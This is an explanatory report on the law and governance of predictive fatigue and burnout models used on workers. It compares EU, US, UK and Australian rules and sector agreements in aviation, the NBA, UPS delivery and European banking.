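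The employer should agree on a response plan before turning the model on. The plan should state who receives each kind of flag, how soon they must act and what they may do. A confirmed eye closure at the wheel might require a stop within minutes, while a high burnout score might lead to an offer of a consultation within two weeks. The employer should then record what it did so that it can show it acted reasonably. If it doesn't have enough nurses or relief drivers to follow the plan, it shouldn't start producing the flags.

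### Explanation, appeal and correction

A score such as 0.6 doesn't explain a decision to a worker, who needs to know what happened because of the flag, which data counted most, how often such flags are wrong and what could change the result. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document that the Assembly committee quotes, calls for people to know how a system contributed to an outcome even when it wasn't the only factor. The description of data under SB 947 is narrower, since it could help a worker spot a wrong number of hours but doesn't have to show how much those hours mattered.

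A worker who would lose pay, work or standing because of a prediction should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, and to bring a representative. The employer should wait until the appeal is over before acting. If there is immediate danger, the employer can act at once but should keep paying the worker during the appeal. The offer of a break needs no appeal procedure because the worker can decline it.

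If the roster shows that a driver worked a double shift but a colleague covered half of it, the employer should correct the roster, run the model again, repay any lost wages and check whether the same error affected others. A prediction can also be wrong when the data are correct. If a nurse finds that a flagged worker is well, that finding should replace the flag in the records, since a manager who sees both may remember only the flag. SB 947 gives employees someone to contact but no right to appeal or to have data corrected.

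### Review after launch and switching off

Once the system is running, someone has to monitor how all of it affects workers. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* recommends shared oversight within the organisation, for example through an AI committee. For a predictive model, the committee should include worker representatives and someone from the occupational health service, and it should have the power to suspend the model. It can work with totals showing how many flags led to each response, how often reviewers disagreed, how many appeals succeeded, and whether flagged workers ended up better off. If nobody appeals, the committee should ask workers whether they were afraid to, and let them answer anonymously.

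The employer also needs a log of every change to the model. Six Dijkstra and colleagues warn that changes may go unrecorded once a tool moves from development into routine use. A new version can flag different people, so the employer should repeat the accuracy and fairness tests before acting on the new scores.

The committee should suspend the model immediately if a sensor fails, if managers use scores for a forbidden purpose, or if reviewers can't keep up with the flags. It should shut the model down permanently if the employer has removed the hazard, if a simple limit on hours works as well, or if the agreed trial period ends without evidence of benefit. The Blueprint also lists removing a system from use as a possible outcome of testing and monitoring.

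Switching off a safety alarm can be dangerous because drivers may rely on it. They need to know exactly when it will be switched off, and may need extra stops until another safeguard is in place. If the committee withdraws a model because its flags were unreliable, the employer should reopen the decisions it based on those flags and repay workers for any shifts they lost if a flag was the only evidence.

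## Finding the laws that apply and the gaps they leave

An employer planning to use a predictive model on workers has to check several laws. Most of the relevant rules cover either a broader subject, such as personal data, disability or AI products in general, or a narrower group, such as people who find work through an app. Several laws can therefore apply to the same model without any of them specifying how accurate it has to be.

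This was the position on 5 December 2026:

| Law | Whom it protects | Against what | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR (EU) | Anyone whose data an employer in the EU processes | Unjustified or excessive processing, and serious decisions made by software alone | May 2018 |
| AI Act, emotion ban (EU) | Workers | AI that infers emotions from biometric data | February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Workers whom AI evaluates, promotes, dismisses or assigns to tasks | Poorly tested or unsupervised systems | 2 December 2027 |
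| Platform Work Directive (EU) | People who work through digital platforms | Inferences about health or emotions, unexplained decisions, dismissal by software | 2 December 2026, if national law is in place |
| Quality Jobs Act (EU) | Probably employees in general | Not yet known | No proposal yet |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Unexplained decisions, deactivation without review | After ratification and entry into force |
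| Americans with Disabilities Act | Applicants and employees, if the employer has at least 15 employees | Disability discrimination, unjustified medical examinations | 1992 (1994 for smaller employers) |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (US) | The same group | Collection and use of genetic information, including family medical history | 2009 |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions (California) | Workers at larger for-profit businesses | Serious decisions by software without notice | 1 January 2027 |
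| AB 1883 (California) | Workers | AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | Employees | Discipline or dismissal based on software alone | 1 July 2027 |
| FAIR Act (New Jersey) | Workers | Unassessed systems, decisions that rest on AI output | 18 months after enactment, if it passes |
| Data protection and equality law (UK) | Workers | Unjustified processing, disability discrimination | 2018 and 2010 |
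| Psychosocial safety rules (Australia) | Workers | Unmanaged hazards to mental health | Varies by state |

### Data protection and the AI Act

The GDPR applies most broadly, because a prediction about a named worker is personal data however it was produced. In most cases the employer needs a legal ground other than consent, and it must assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. A burnout score is therefore very likely to count as health data, even if the model uses only rosters.

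The GDPR is much vaguer about monitoring. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) says the regulation is open to interpretation about whether and when employers may use certain forms of employee monitoring.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that a little human participation may take a decision outside this rule, even when the software influenced it considerably. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about German credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies strongly on it. It is unclear how far this ruling extends to a ward manager who glances at a fatigue score.

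Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements, so an employer with sites in several countries can't rely on the GDPR alone. In Finland, an employer may process only data that are directly necessary for the employment relationship, even if the employee consents to more. Italian employers generally need a union agreement or a permit from the labour inspectorate before they install equipment that can monitor workers remotely. In a 2023 ruling on livestreamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that national rules under Article 88 must add specific protections and can't simply repeat the GDPR. The decision put a similar German federal provision in doubt.

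The AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or working conditions, to assign tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. The provider has the heaviest duties and must manage risks, document the system and declare its accuracy. Employers must inform workers, ensure human oversight, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. Pape lists only the first two of these duties. Workers can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on the system's output.

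None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the digital omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the new date for the category that includes employment is 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay should give time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be ready.

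The 16-month delay can leave some systems exempt for much longer, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells a burnout model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore not have to follow these rules for years, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway.

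The AI Act doesn't cover tools that aren't AI. Suppose a company takes everyone with more than 37 hours of monthly overtime off night shifts. A person wrote that rule, so it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI, even if a machine-learning model would remove the same people. Aloisi and De Stefano count this among the main gaps in EU law.

### Rules for platforms only

The EU's strictest limits on inferences about workers apply only to digital labour platforms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, defines such a platform by four features: it provides a service at least partly online, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps are obvious examples.

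A platform may not use automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their health or whether they have a disability. It may not use them to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work.

These bans contain no exception for safety. A burnout model for couriers is plainly illegal, but a drowsiness alarm is harder to classify because the directive doesn't define "state of health". The AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, but that doesn't settle whether it is a state of health under the directive. A platform worried about tired drivers can avoid the problem by capping their logged-in hours.

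The directive also sets unusually concrete rules for decisions. Only a human may suspend an account or end a contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it and protection from dismissal for doing so. SB 947 doesn't give California's reviewers that protection. Every two years, the platform must evaluate how the system's decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. If it has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert to advise those representatives. Fines for breaking the data rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same maximum as under the GDPR.

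The directive's limits on data cover all platform workers, including the self-employed, but its safety provisions cover only those with an employment relationship. A platform has to assess whether its algorithms expose these workers to accidents or psychosocial risks (risks to mental health from the way work is organised), and may not use the algorithms to put undue pressure on them. Self-employed couriers don't have these protections, though they can be under the same pressure to ride fast.

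Whether these rules already work in practice depends on the country. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day the Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

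Outside the EU, the nearest equivalent is Convention No. 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. Under Articles 13 to 15, countries must require platforms to tell workers about systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. When such a system produces a seriously adverse decision, the worker can ask for a written explanation and, if the decision concerns non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, a review with appropriate human involvement.

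The ILO adopted its convention on platform workers by 406 votes to 8, with 38 abstentions. Each ILO member has four votes, two for its government and one each for its employers and workers, so the eight are individual votes, although Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* describes them as countries. Bot Populi reports that only the United States and New Zealand governments voted against. The UK government abstained.

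A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and only once it has entered into force, so the one adopted by a large majority in June does not yet protect any workers. It also does not cover conventional employment, where most algorithmic management now happens. Wolters Kluwer cites an OECD survey in which 90% of US managers, and an average of 79% in the European countries covered, worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool.

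*Same Algorithm, Different Rights* proposes using the convention as a benchmark for those firms too. Workers need an explanation whenever software shapes a decision about their livelihood and they can't see how, whether or not they work through an app. The ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers is a precedent, because it dealt with problems that later ILO standards took up for workers in general. This is a good argument for similar rights but, as the article accepts, not for identical ones. An employee who can already appeal through a union or a labour court may need less from a new law than a courier whose only contact with the company is a chat window.

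### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission intends to close some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, but there was no sign of a published text by 5 December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped for adoption in early December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says that the second consultation of unions and employers ran until 28 September, and that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

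Algorithmic management is one of five areas under discussion, along with health and safety, subcontracting, restructuring and enforcement. In December 2025, Parliament asked for a directive on it that would include human oversight and consultation of workers. According to Pape, the European Trade Union Confederation wants a "human in control" principle, while BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation would harm competitiveness. Aloisi and De Stefano would add a duty to suspend harmful systems and a ban on monitoring union activity.

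For burnout models, the health and safety part could matter more. *Psychosocial risks at work* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) finds that EU law covers psychosocial risks only implicitly and has no specific requirements to prevent them. Employers have a general duty to protect health in every aspect of work, but *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) cites two Commission peer reviews in which some member states considered general duties insufficient for these risks.

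In October 2026 Parliament voted by 413 to 210 for binding rules, and the Commission has three months to respond. Williams Jimenez wants employers to assess workload, working time, autonomy and the clarity of people's roles, and to act on what they find. Small firms would get simpler tools rather than an exemption. Such a law would rightly push a hospital to look at its rosters before its nurses' scores.

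This protection probably won't arrive soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws was five years later. At the same pace, a Quality Jobs Act proposed this month would take full effect in December 2031.

### United States

No general federal law covers workplace monitoring or prediction, so the most useful federal protection comes from discrimination law. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may require an employee to have a medical examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Voluntary health programmes are an exception. The employer must keep the results confidential and apart from ordinary personnel files, but may tell supervisors about necessary work restrictions and accommodations.

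The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act protects family medical history, so an employer that asks about a parent's depression to improve a burnout model would normally break the law, even if nobody takes a DNA sample. The act doesn't cover discrimination based on an illness the worker already has.

In December 2024 the EEOC, which enforces both laws, warned in a fact sheet on wearables that using devices that collect information about physical or mental conditions, such as blood pressure monitors, may count as a medical examination. The fact sheet never had the force of law, and the agency removed its guidance on AI from its website after the change of administration in January 2025. Employers shouldn't treat the fact sheet as current policy, but the statute it interpreted hasn't changed.

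States have been more active. Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, count more than 350 technology bills and laws that unions introduced or that directly affect workers. Most are only bills, and none of the broad proposals the paper discusses on monitoring and algorithmic management became law in 2025.

California has since gone further with a package of laws signed in September 2026. Besides AB 1883 on emotion inference and SB 947 on discipline and dismissal, the package includes two narrower laws. Xinhua reports that SB 951 adds information about AI to the notices employers already have to give before certain mass layoffs, and that AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

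The state's privacy agency has separate rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and work assignments, and give people notice, access to information and in some cases a right to opt out. Khan and Bernhardt report that the agency weakened the rules considerably after technology companies opposed them. The final rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. They do not cover a decision made by a manager who understands the score, considers other information and has the power to decide otherwise.

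New Jersey's bill, the Fair AI Regulations at Work (FAIR) Act, would be stronger than anything California has passed. *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the bill, lists its main provisions. Before using a system, an employer would need an independent impact assessment, filed in a public registry, and would have to give workers 60 days' notice. No employment decision could rest "exclusively or determinatively" on AI output. Workers could see their data, appeal to a human, and sue. Vendors would share liability with employers.

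The bill would also forbid inferring any trait "not directly related to job performance". That may not rule out burnout scores, because a hospital could argue that exhaustion directly affects a nurse's work. Both versions of the bill were still in committee on 27 September 2026. Even if New Jersey enacted it in January 2027, it wouldn't take effect until mid-2028.

### United Kingdom and Australia

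The UK kept the GDPR as national law after Brexit but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make serious decisions by software alone, provided people can learn about the decision, contest it and get human intervention. The earlier, stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data. The Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, and safety law requires them to assess risks to health, including stress. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk rules.

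Australian privacy law leaves a larger gap, because it exempts much of what private employers do with their employees' records. In October 2026 the Human Technology Institute in Sydney called Australia's surveillance laws "complicated, confusing and riddled with gaps", as Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports. The institute wants a legal test requiring monitoring to be "fair and reasonable", and a right to take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. It would leave detailed rules for particular workplaces to bargaining agreements and awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation.

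Some Australian states have proposed their own rules. In July 2026 Victoria proposed to ban the use of biometrics to read workers' emotions, and to allow biometric data collection only where no less intrusive option is available. New South Wales introduced legislation in late 2025 on AI and automated systems that allocate work, including powers for unions to investigate them. Australian safety regulations go further than EU law on burnout because they expressly require employers to manage psychosocial hazards.

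### A burnout score for hospital nurses

Suppose a vendor offers a model that uses rosters, overtime, sick leave and activity in electronic patient records to give each nurse a weekly burnout score from 0 to 100. The ward manager uses the scores to decide who gets night shifts and extra hours. Three hospitals are considering the model: a private hospital in Hamburg with a works council, a nonprofit in Los Angeles and a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in London.

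The Hamburg hospital faces the most legal hurdles. It has to justify processing health data under the GDPR. It could cite its duties as an employer or occupational medicine, but occupational medicine is a weak justification when the score goes to a ward manager who has no medical duty of secrecy towards the nurses. The hospital must also carry out an impact assessment and get the works council's agreement. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't apply because the data aren't biometric. From December 2027, the system will probably count as high-risk because it helps assign work based on personal traits. That classification would be much less certain if the hospital used the same model only to offer confidential counselling.

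In Los Angeles, the outcome depends on definitions not written with such a model in mind. The ADA's limits apply if the score is a medical examination. The nurses' lawyers would argue that it is, because the model is designed to reveal a mental health problem. The hospital would reply that it asked no questions, tested nobody and only analysed its own records. California's disability law raises much the same issue.

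The other California rules may not help the nurses either. SB 947 doesn't cover a change of shifts unless it amounts to discipline, and it's unclear whether AB 1883 covers burnout. The state's privacy rules apply to for-profit businesses, so they exclude nonprofit hospitals but may cover commercial ones. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't fill the gap because it excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer.

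The London hospital would face questions like those in Hamburg about health data and impact assessment. Its unions can negotiate over the model but have no statutory veto, and no AI Act will later require the vendor to declare the model's accuracy. If a nurse's burnout involves a disability, the Equality Act also limits how the hospital may respond.

On the three questions that matter most to the nurses, the hospitals would find little firm guidance:

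| | Hamburg | Los Angeles | London |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How accurate must the score be? | No minimum; a declared accuracy from late 2027 if high-risk | No minimum | No minimum |
| Which purposes are acceptable? | Those the hospital can justify and the works council accepts | Most, unless discrimination law or another specific ban applies | Those the hospital can justify |
| Who may see a score? | People with a justified need | No clear limit, unless it is a medical result | People with a justified need |

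In Europe, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the AI Act will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, but neither specifies a number. If 10% of the nurses are burnt out and the model performs like the Taiwanese fatigue model at its lower threshold, 78% of its flags will be wrong, and a hospital can't tell from any of these laws whether that is accurate enough.

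Medical device law might require better evidence, since it covers software intended to predict or diagnose disease. But the World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. A vendor that advertises "burnout risk" instead of "depression" therefore has a fair chance of avoiding the law, even if its model flags the same nurses.

It makes sense for a general law to leave these matters open, because the accuracy a hospital needs depends on what it does with a flag. Requiring at least 50% of flags to be right would stop this hospital from even offering flagged nurses a confidential talk, while requiring only 10% would let it take away their paid shifts. A law that uses words such as "necessary" and "appropriate" can require a different level of accuracy for each use.

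The drawback is that each hospital judges its own case first, and its nurses may wait years for anyone to correct its mistakes. In Amazon's French case, the ruling on appeal came two years after CNIL's fine, and a hospital can learn little about scoring nurses from a ruling on warehouse scanners.

Different rules can also apply to two nurses on the same ward. If one of them gets shifts through a staffing app that meets the EU's definition of a platform, the company behind the app is not allowed to infer burnout. The hospital may still try to justify scoring burnout in a colleague it employs directly.

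### What is missing for particular sectors

Some sector rules apply to predictive models on workers. The Platform Work Directive and Convention No. 193 apply only to platforms, but they define a platform by how a company organises work, so it can offer anything from food delivery to nursing. Transport also has long-standing rules on driver and pilot fatigue.

Some US laws protect particular occupations, but mostly from dangers other than predictions about workers. Khan and Bernhardt describe an Illinois law against replacing mental health workers with AI, and bills that would let nurses override an AI system's recommendations without punishment. These measures concern who treats patients and whose judgement counts. A nurse with the right to reject a model's advice about a patient could still have no right to reject the hospital's prediction about the nurse.

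The gap is therefore narrower than people sometimes claim. Still, for conventional employees in hospitals, warehouses and offices, none of the laws in the table sets a minimum accuracy for a fatigue or burnout model, lists its acceptable purposes or specifies who may see an individual score.

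## Sectors that already have their own rules

Airlines, professional basketball, parcel delivery and European banking have each settled questions that general law leaves open, such as who may see data about a named worker and whether an employer may use it for discipline. Their rules differ, but all deal with the same conflict between employers, who want data for safety or planning, and workers, who fear losing pay or their jobs because of it. Only the banking rules are mainly about AI, and none of the rules set a standard for burnout scores.

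### Airlines: finding errors without punishing pilots

An airliner records hundreds of measurements during a flight, including its speed, height and engine power. Flight data monitoring software searches these recordings afterwards for events such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. The UK CAA's binding rule *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires airlines to have a monitoring programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The programme must be "non-punitive" and protect the sources of the data.

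The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* describes an accepted way to comply. The airline writes a procedure for keeping crews' identities secret. Management signs it, as do representatives nominated by the union or the crews. Only people in listed positions may see the data, and the crews' representatives help assess the data and decide how to respond.

The recordings show what the aircraft did but not why, so someone may have to ask the crew. The procedure must explain how to do this without revealing the crew members' identities. A "broker", a third party whom both management and staff accept, can contact them. In the US the broker is usually called a gatekeeper and normally belongs to the pilots' union.

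Suppose the software finds 100 approaches in a year that were too steep, 60 of them at an airport that handles 5% of the airline's flights. The rate of steep approaches there is about 28 times the rate elsewhere. The broker calls some of the crews and learns that air traffic control kept them high until late in the approach. The safety team gets this explanation without names and can ask the controllers to change their procedure. If pilots expected punishment, some would give a less honest explanation, and the airline might retrain 60 crews for a problem they didn't cause.

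The airline may lift confidentiality for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern, under conditions that the signed procedure sets out in advance. After an accident, investigators' need for the data comes first. If a crew needs a briefing or retraining, the airline should provide it constructively and without punishment.

The regulator can act against an airline that breaks the binding rule, but neither text provides for compensation to a pilot whose name is leaked. The pilot would have to rely on the signed procedure or on employment law.

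In the US, federal rules on flight data protect pilots from the government rather than from their employer. According to FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, monitoring programmes are voluntary. If an airline gets its programme approved, FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using the data in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also protects information that the agency receives from these programmes from public disclosure. Whether the airline may discipline a pilot depends largely on its agreement with the union, so another industry that copied only the federal rules would not limit how employers use the data.

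### A stricter European version

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, revised its standards for monitoring programmes in December 2025. Its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) cites inspections and accident reports as evidence that these programmes needed minimum standards. Under the new standards, someone should validate the events that the software detects. During the consultation, a commenter warned that sharing unvalidated data would damage crews' trust. That is also a good reason to check a fatigue flag before showing it to anyone.

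Airlines should also process the data from at least 80% of recorded flights within 22 days, or before the aircraft has made 10 more flights. Confidentiality is much easier here than in a truck cab because the flight is over, so nobody needs the pilot's name within minutes to prevent a crash.

The revision also responds to function creep by recommending procedures that still protect the crew's identity when people want flight data for purposes other than monitoring. But this is only guidance, and a national authority can't issue a finding against an airline merely for ignoring it. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) applies the changes from 1 January 2028, partly because airlines may have to revise their agreements with crews.

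Pilots had a small part in the consultation. Airlines and their associations sent 95 of the 133 comments, and a pilots' association sent three. One pilots' association was also one of the 15 organisations that reviewed the comments. Comment counts don't measure influence, but pilots probably have more say over the procedure each airline must sign with them.

EASA expects the revision to improve safety and make flight assessments fairer to crews, but it plans no specific evaluation. Isolating the effect of flight data monitoring on past accident rates would be difficult because aircraft, training and warning systems improved over the same decades.

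### What pilots keep from their doctors

An airline pilot needs a medical certificate, which only authorised examiners can issue and which must be renewed every year. Anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending it. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot who had been severely depressed for weeks and hadn't told the airline deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board.

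*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union. Of these, 28.3% didn't want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. A fifth of the pilots skipped this question, and among those who answered, the share was 36%.

More worryingly, pilots with signs of anxiety were less willing to disclose their symptoms. Among those whose questionnaire scores indicated an anxiety disorder, 83 of the 122 who answered (68%) didn't want to disclose, compared with 184 of 693 (27%) among those with no signs of anxiety. If the pilots acted on these answers, an examination that relied entirely on what they said would have a sensitivity of at most 32% for anxiety.

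Fear of losing their certificate also keeps pilots away from doctors in general. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* found that 56% of 3,765 US pilots and 55% of 1,405 Canadian pilots had avoided healthcare in some way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66% of paid civilian pilots had done so, compared with 44% of unpaid ones. This gap is consistent with pilots protecting their income, though the two groups may differ in other ways. About 15% of civilian pilots said they had flown with a new symptom they thought a doctor should evaluate.

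None of these surveys used a random sample, and pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Pilots also have reasons other than the certificate to keep quiet. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review, describes stigma and a culture of self-reliance. It puts the prevalence of major depression among pilots at 1.9% to 12.6%, similar to that in the general population, but disclosure is disproportionately low.

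In the French survey, 54% of pilots were willing to report symptoms if a procedure ensured that their careers wouldn't suffer. A regulator can't honestly promise that, because some severely depressed pilots shouldn't fly. An airline could promise to keep paying pilots during treatment and to give them a clear route back to work. Since 2021, EU rules have required airlines to give pilots access to a support programme, which can help them before a problem threatens their fitness to fly.

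A hospital that takes shifts away from nurses with high burnout scores would give them the same reason to hide their symptoms.

### Basketball: a fitness tracker that can't affect a contract

US basketball teams use wearable devices to track players' movement, heart rate and sleep. Sports Illustrated's *NBA teams banned from using wearables data in contract negotiations, player transactions* (2017) reported that a new collective agreement would limit what teams could do with the data. The current rules are in the NBA and NBPA's *Player Health and Wellness*, an article of the 2023 collective agreement between the league and the players' union. According to the NBPA's *Collective Bargaining Agreement (CBA)*, the agreement runs through the 2029–30 season, but either side can opt out a year earlier.

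A committee with three members from each side decides which devices teams may use. Members normally can't have a financial interest in a company that makes wearables. The committee checks whether a device could harm anyone and whether it measures what it is supposed to. The two sides share the cost of experts. The University of Michigan's *Device evaluation for professional sport* describes the testing programme, in which the university is a research partner.

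Approval covers individual measurements as well as whole devices. If a wristband's heart rate measurement passes but another measurement fails, teams may use only the heart rate. This is a good rule for any workplace, since a vendor can otherwise use one accurate measurement to sell several poor ones.

Before asking a player to wear a device, the team must explain in writing what it measures, what each measurement means and how the player would benefit. The player can refuse or stop at any time. Players have full access to their own data. Team staff may see it too, but only for health, performance and tactics. Nobody may use or mention the data in contract talks or when deciding whether to trade or release a player. If the union proves a violation, an arbitrator can fine the team up to $250,000.

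The maximum fine may not deter a team. Suppose a player's data persuade a team to offer $38 million instead of $40 million. The team saves $2 million, eight times the maximum fine, so it would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to get caught, and only fear for its reputation might stop it. Violations are also hard to prove, because the team can attribute the lower offer to the player's age or recent games.

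The data can also affect a player's pay legally, because a coach may use them to decide who plays. A player who gets fewer minutes will score fewer points and will probably get a worse contract, even if nobody mentions the wristband data in the negotiations.

Wearables are banned in games for now. The league would prefer them to be compulsory, while the union wants them to be voluntary and the rules on commercial use to change. Until they agree, teams may not publish or sell data from players' practice sessions. This default favours the players because the league gains nothing by refusing to compromise.

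Players who haven't yet joined the league have much weaker protection, and they had no say in the agreement. Those invited to the Draft Combine, an event held before teams choose new players, must undergo medical tests and an analysis of how they move. If they refuse without an accepted excuse, teams can't select them that year. Teams may use the results to decide whom to pick, although an arbitrator can fine teams up to $1 million for breaking the confidentiality rules.

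The agreement also has a procedure for players whose health may put their lives in danger. If a doctor advises that a player is unfit, the league, the team or the union can refer the case to a panel of three doctors. The league appoints one, the union appoints another, and those two choose the third. The player can't play until the panel approves, and must then sign a statement accepting the risk. A team that still disagrees may keep the player off the court, but normally has to trade them, release them or change their contract within a set time. Neither side controls the result, and the process is much closer to an individual assessment than a risk score is.

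### Parcel delivery: cameras that face the driver

The most detailed rules on cab cameras are in the *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters, a US union. The two sides negotiated it in July 2023, and union members approved it the following month.

UPS may not record video or sound inside the cab. If a device includes a camera that faces the driver, the company must disable it and prove it has done so if the union asks. UPS may use cameras that face the road, but not for discipline.

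The contract treats sensors differently from cameras. The employer may use a driver-facing sensor to sound an alert when the driver seems distracted, and to help identify what new drivers need to practise during training or their 30-day probation. It may not use the sensor in discipline at all, or reject a new driver based only on the sensor. The wording leaves some doubt about whether experienced drivers may get the alerts too. In a summary for members, Teamsters (2023) describe the sensors as only for training new drivers.

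Managers can still see location and vehicle data, but they generally can't discipline anyone based on these alone, except for dishonesty, meaning an intentional attempt to defraud the company. A driver who misremembers where the van was isn't dishonest merely because the GPS shows something else. For any other violation that could lead to dismissal, the company needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence. This is stricter than California's SB 947, which lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output.

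The previous contract had a weaker rule, which prevented UPS from firing drivers based solely on technology but allowed other forms of discipline, according to *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* by TDU, a reform group within the union. TDU also warned that the new devices could record continuously or stream live video if management turned those functions on. The Teamsters obtained a similar ban at DHL, where TDU reports that an agreement for 2022 to 2026, covering 3,500 workers, required the company to disable driver-facing cameras and sound recording.

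Whether UPS follows the rules is disputed. WSWS's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) alleges that the company uses AI to analyse drivers' behaviour despite the contract. WSWS is a socialist website hostile to the union's leadership, and its allegation is not enough to establish a breach. The contract may also allow some AI analysis, since a sensor that detects distraction has to analyse the driver in some way. The union can find out more by demanding proof that the cameras are off.

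A driver who thinks UPS has broken the rules can file a grievance, and an unresolved case can go to binding arbitration. But the camera clause sets no fixed penalty. Another clause in the contract requires UPS to pay the affected employee up to four times the normal hourly rate if a supervisor repeatedly does work reserved for union members. A similar payment for each day of prohibited recording would give the company a much clearer reason to keep the cameras off.

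The camera ban may also reduce safety. For experienced drivers, the UPS contract rules out the alerts to the company that made such a difference in the Australian freight trial. This probably matters little on daytime delivery rounds, where drivers stop every few minutes, but the contract also covers long-distance drivers who work at night. For them, the union could accept alerts that a dispatcher must use to arrange a rest stop and nobody may add to a disciplinary record.

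### Banking: principles without penalties

In May 2024, three European banking associations and UNI Europa Finance, a federation of finance unions, signed the *Joint Declaration on Employment Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*. The declaration covers hiring, staff planning and "people analytics", which includes measuring performance, engagement and wellbeing.

The signatories want AI surveillance to be limited, transparent and proportionate. A human has to make decisions about using these tools, following a process set in advance and discussed with worker representatives. Employees should be able to challenge significant decisions about them, and software alone should never decide on promotion, sanctions or performance ratings. Barclays quietly extended an anonymous desk-time tool to named individuals, which managers couldn't do in a bank that followed these principles.

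The declaration's strictest rule is that banks should not collect data on physical health or psychological or emotional wellbeing unless national law or a collective agreement provides otherwise. This is a useful default because a bank that wants to monitor stress has to negotiate first or point to a law. But the rule mentions only collecting data, so a bank could argue that it doesn't apply to a model that infers burnout from calendars and login times. The declaration would protect staff better if it also covered inferences.

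It also relies less on individual consent than most company policies do. Banks shouldn't sell workers' data unless all parties consent, so an individual employee's agreement isn't enough. The signatories recommend regular joint assessments of the health and safety risks of algorithmic management, including any stress caused by monitoring.

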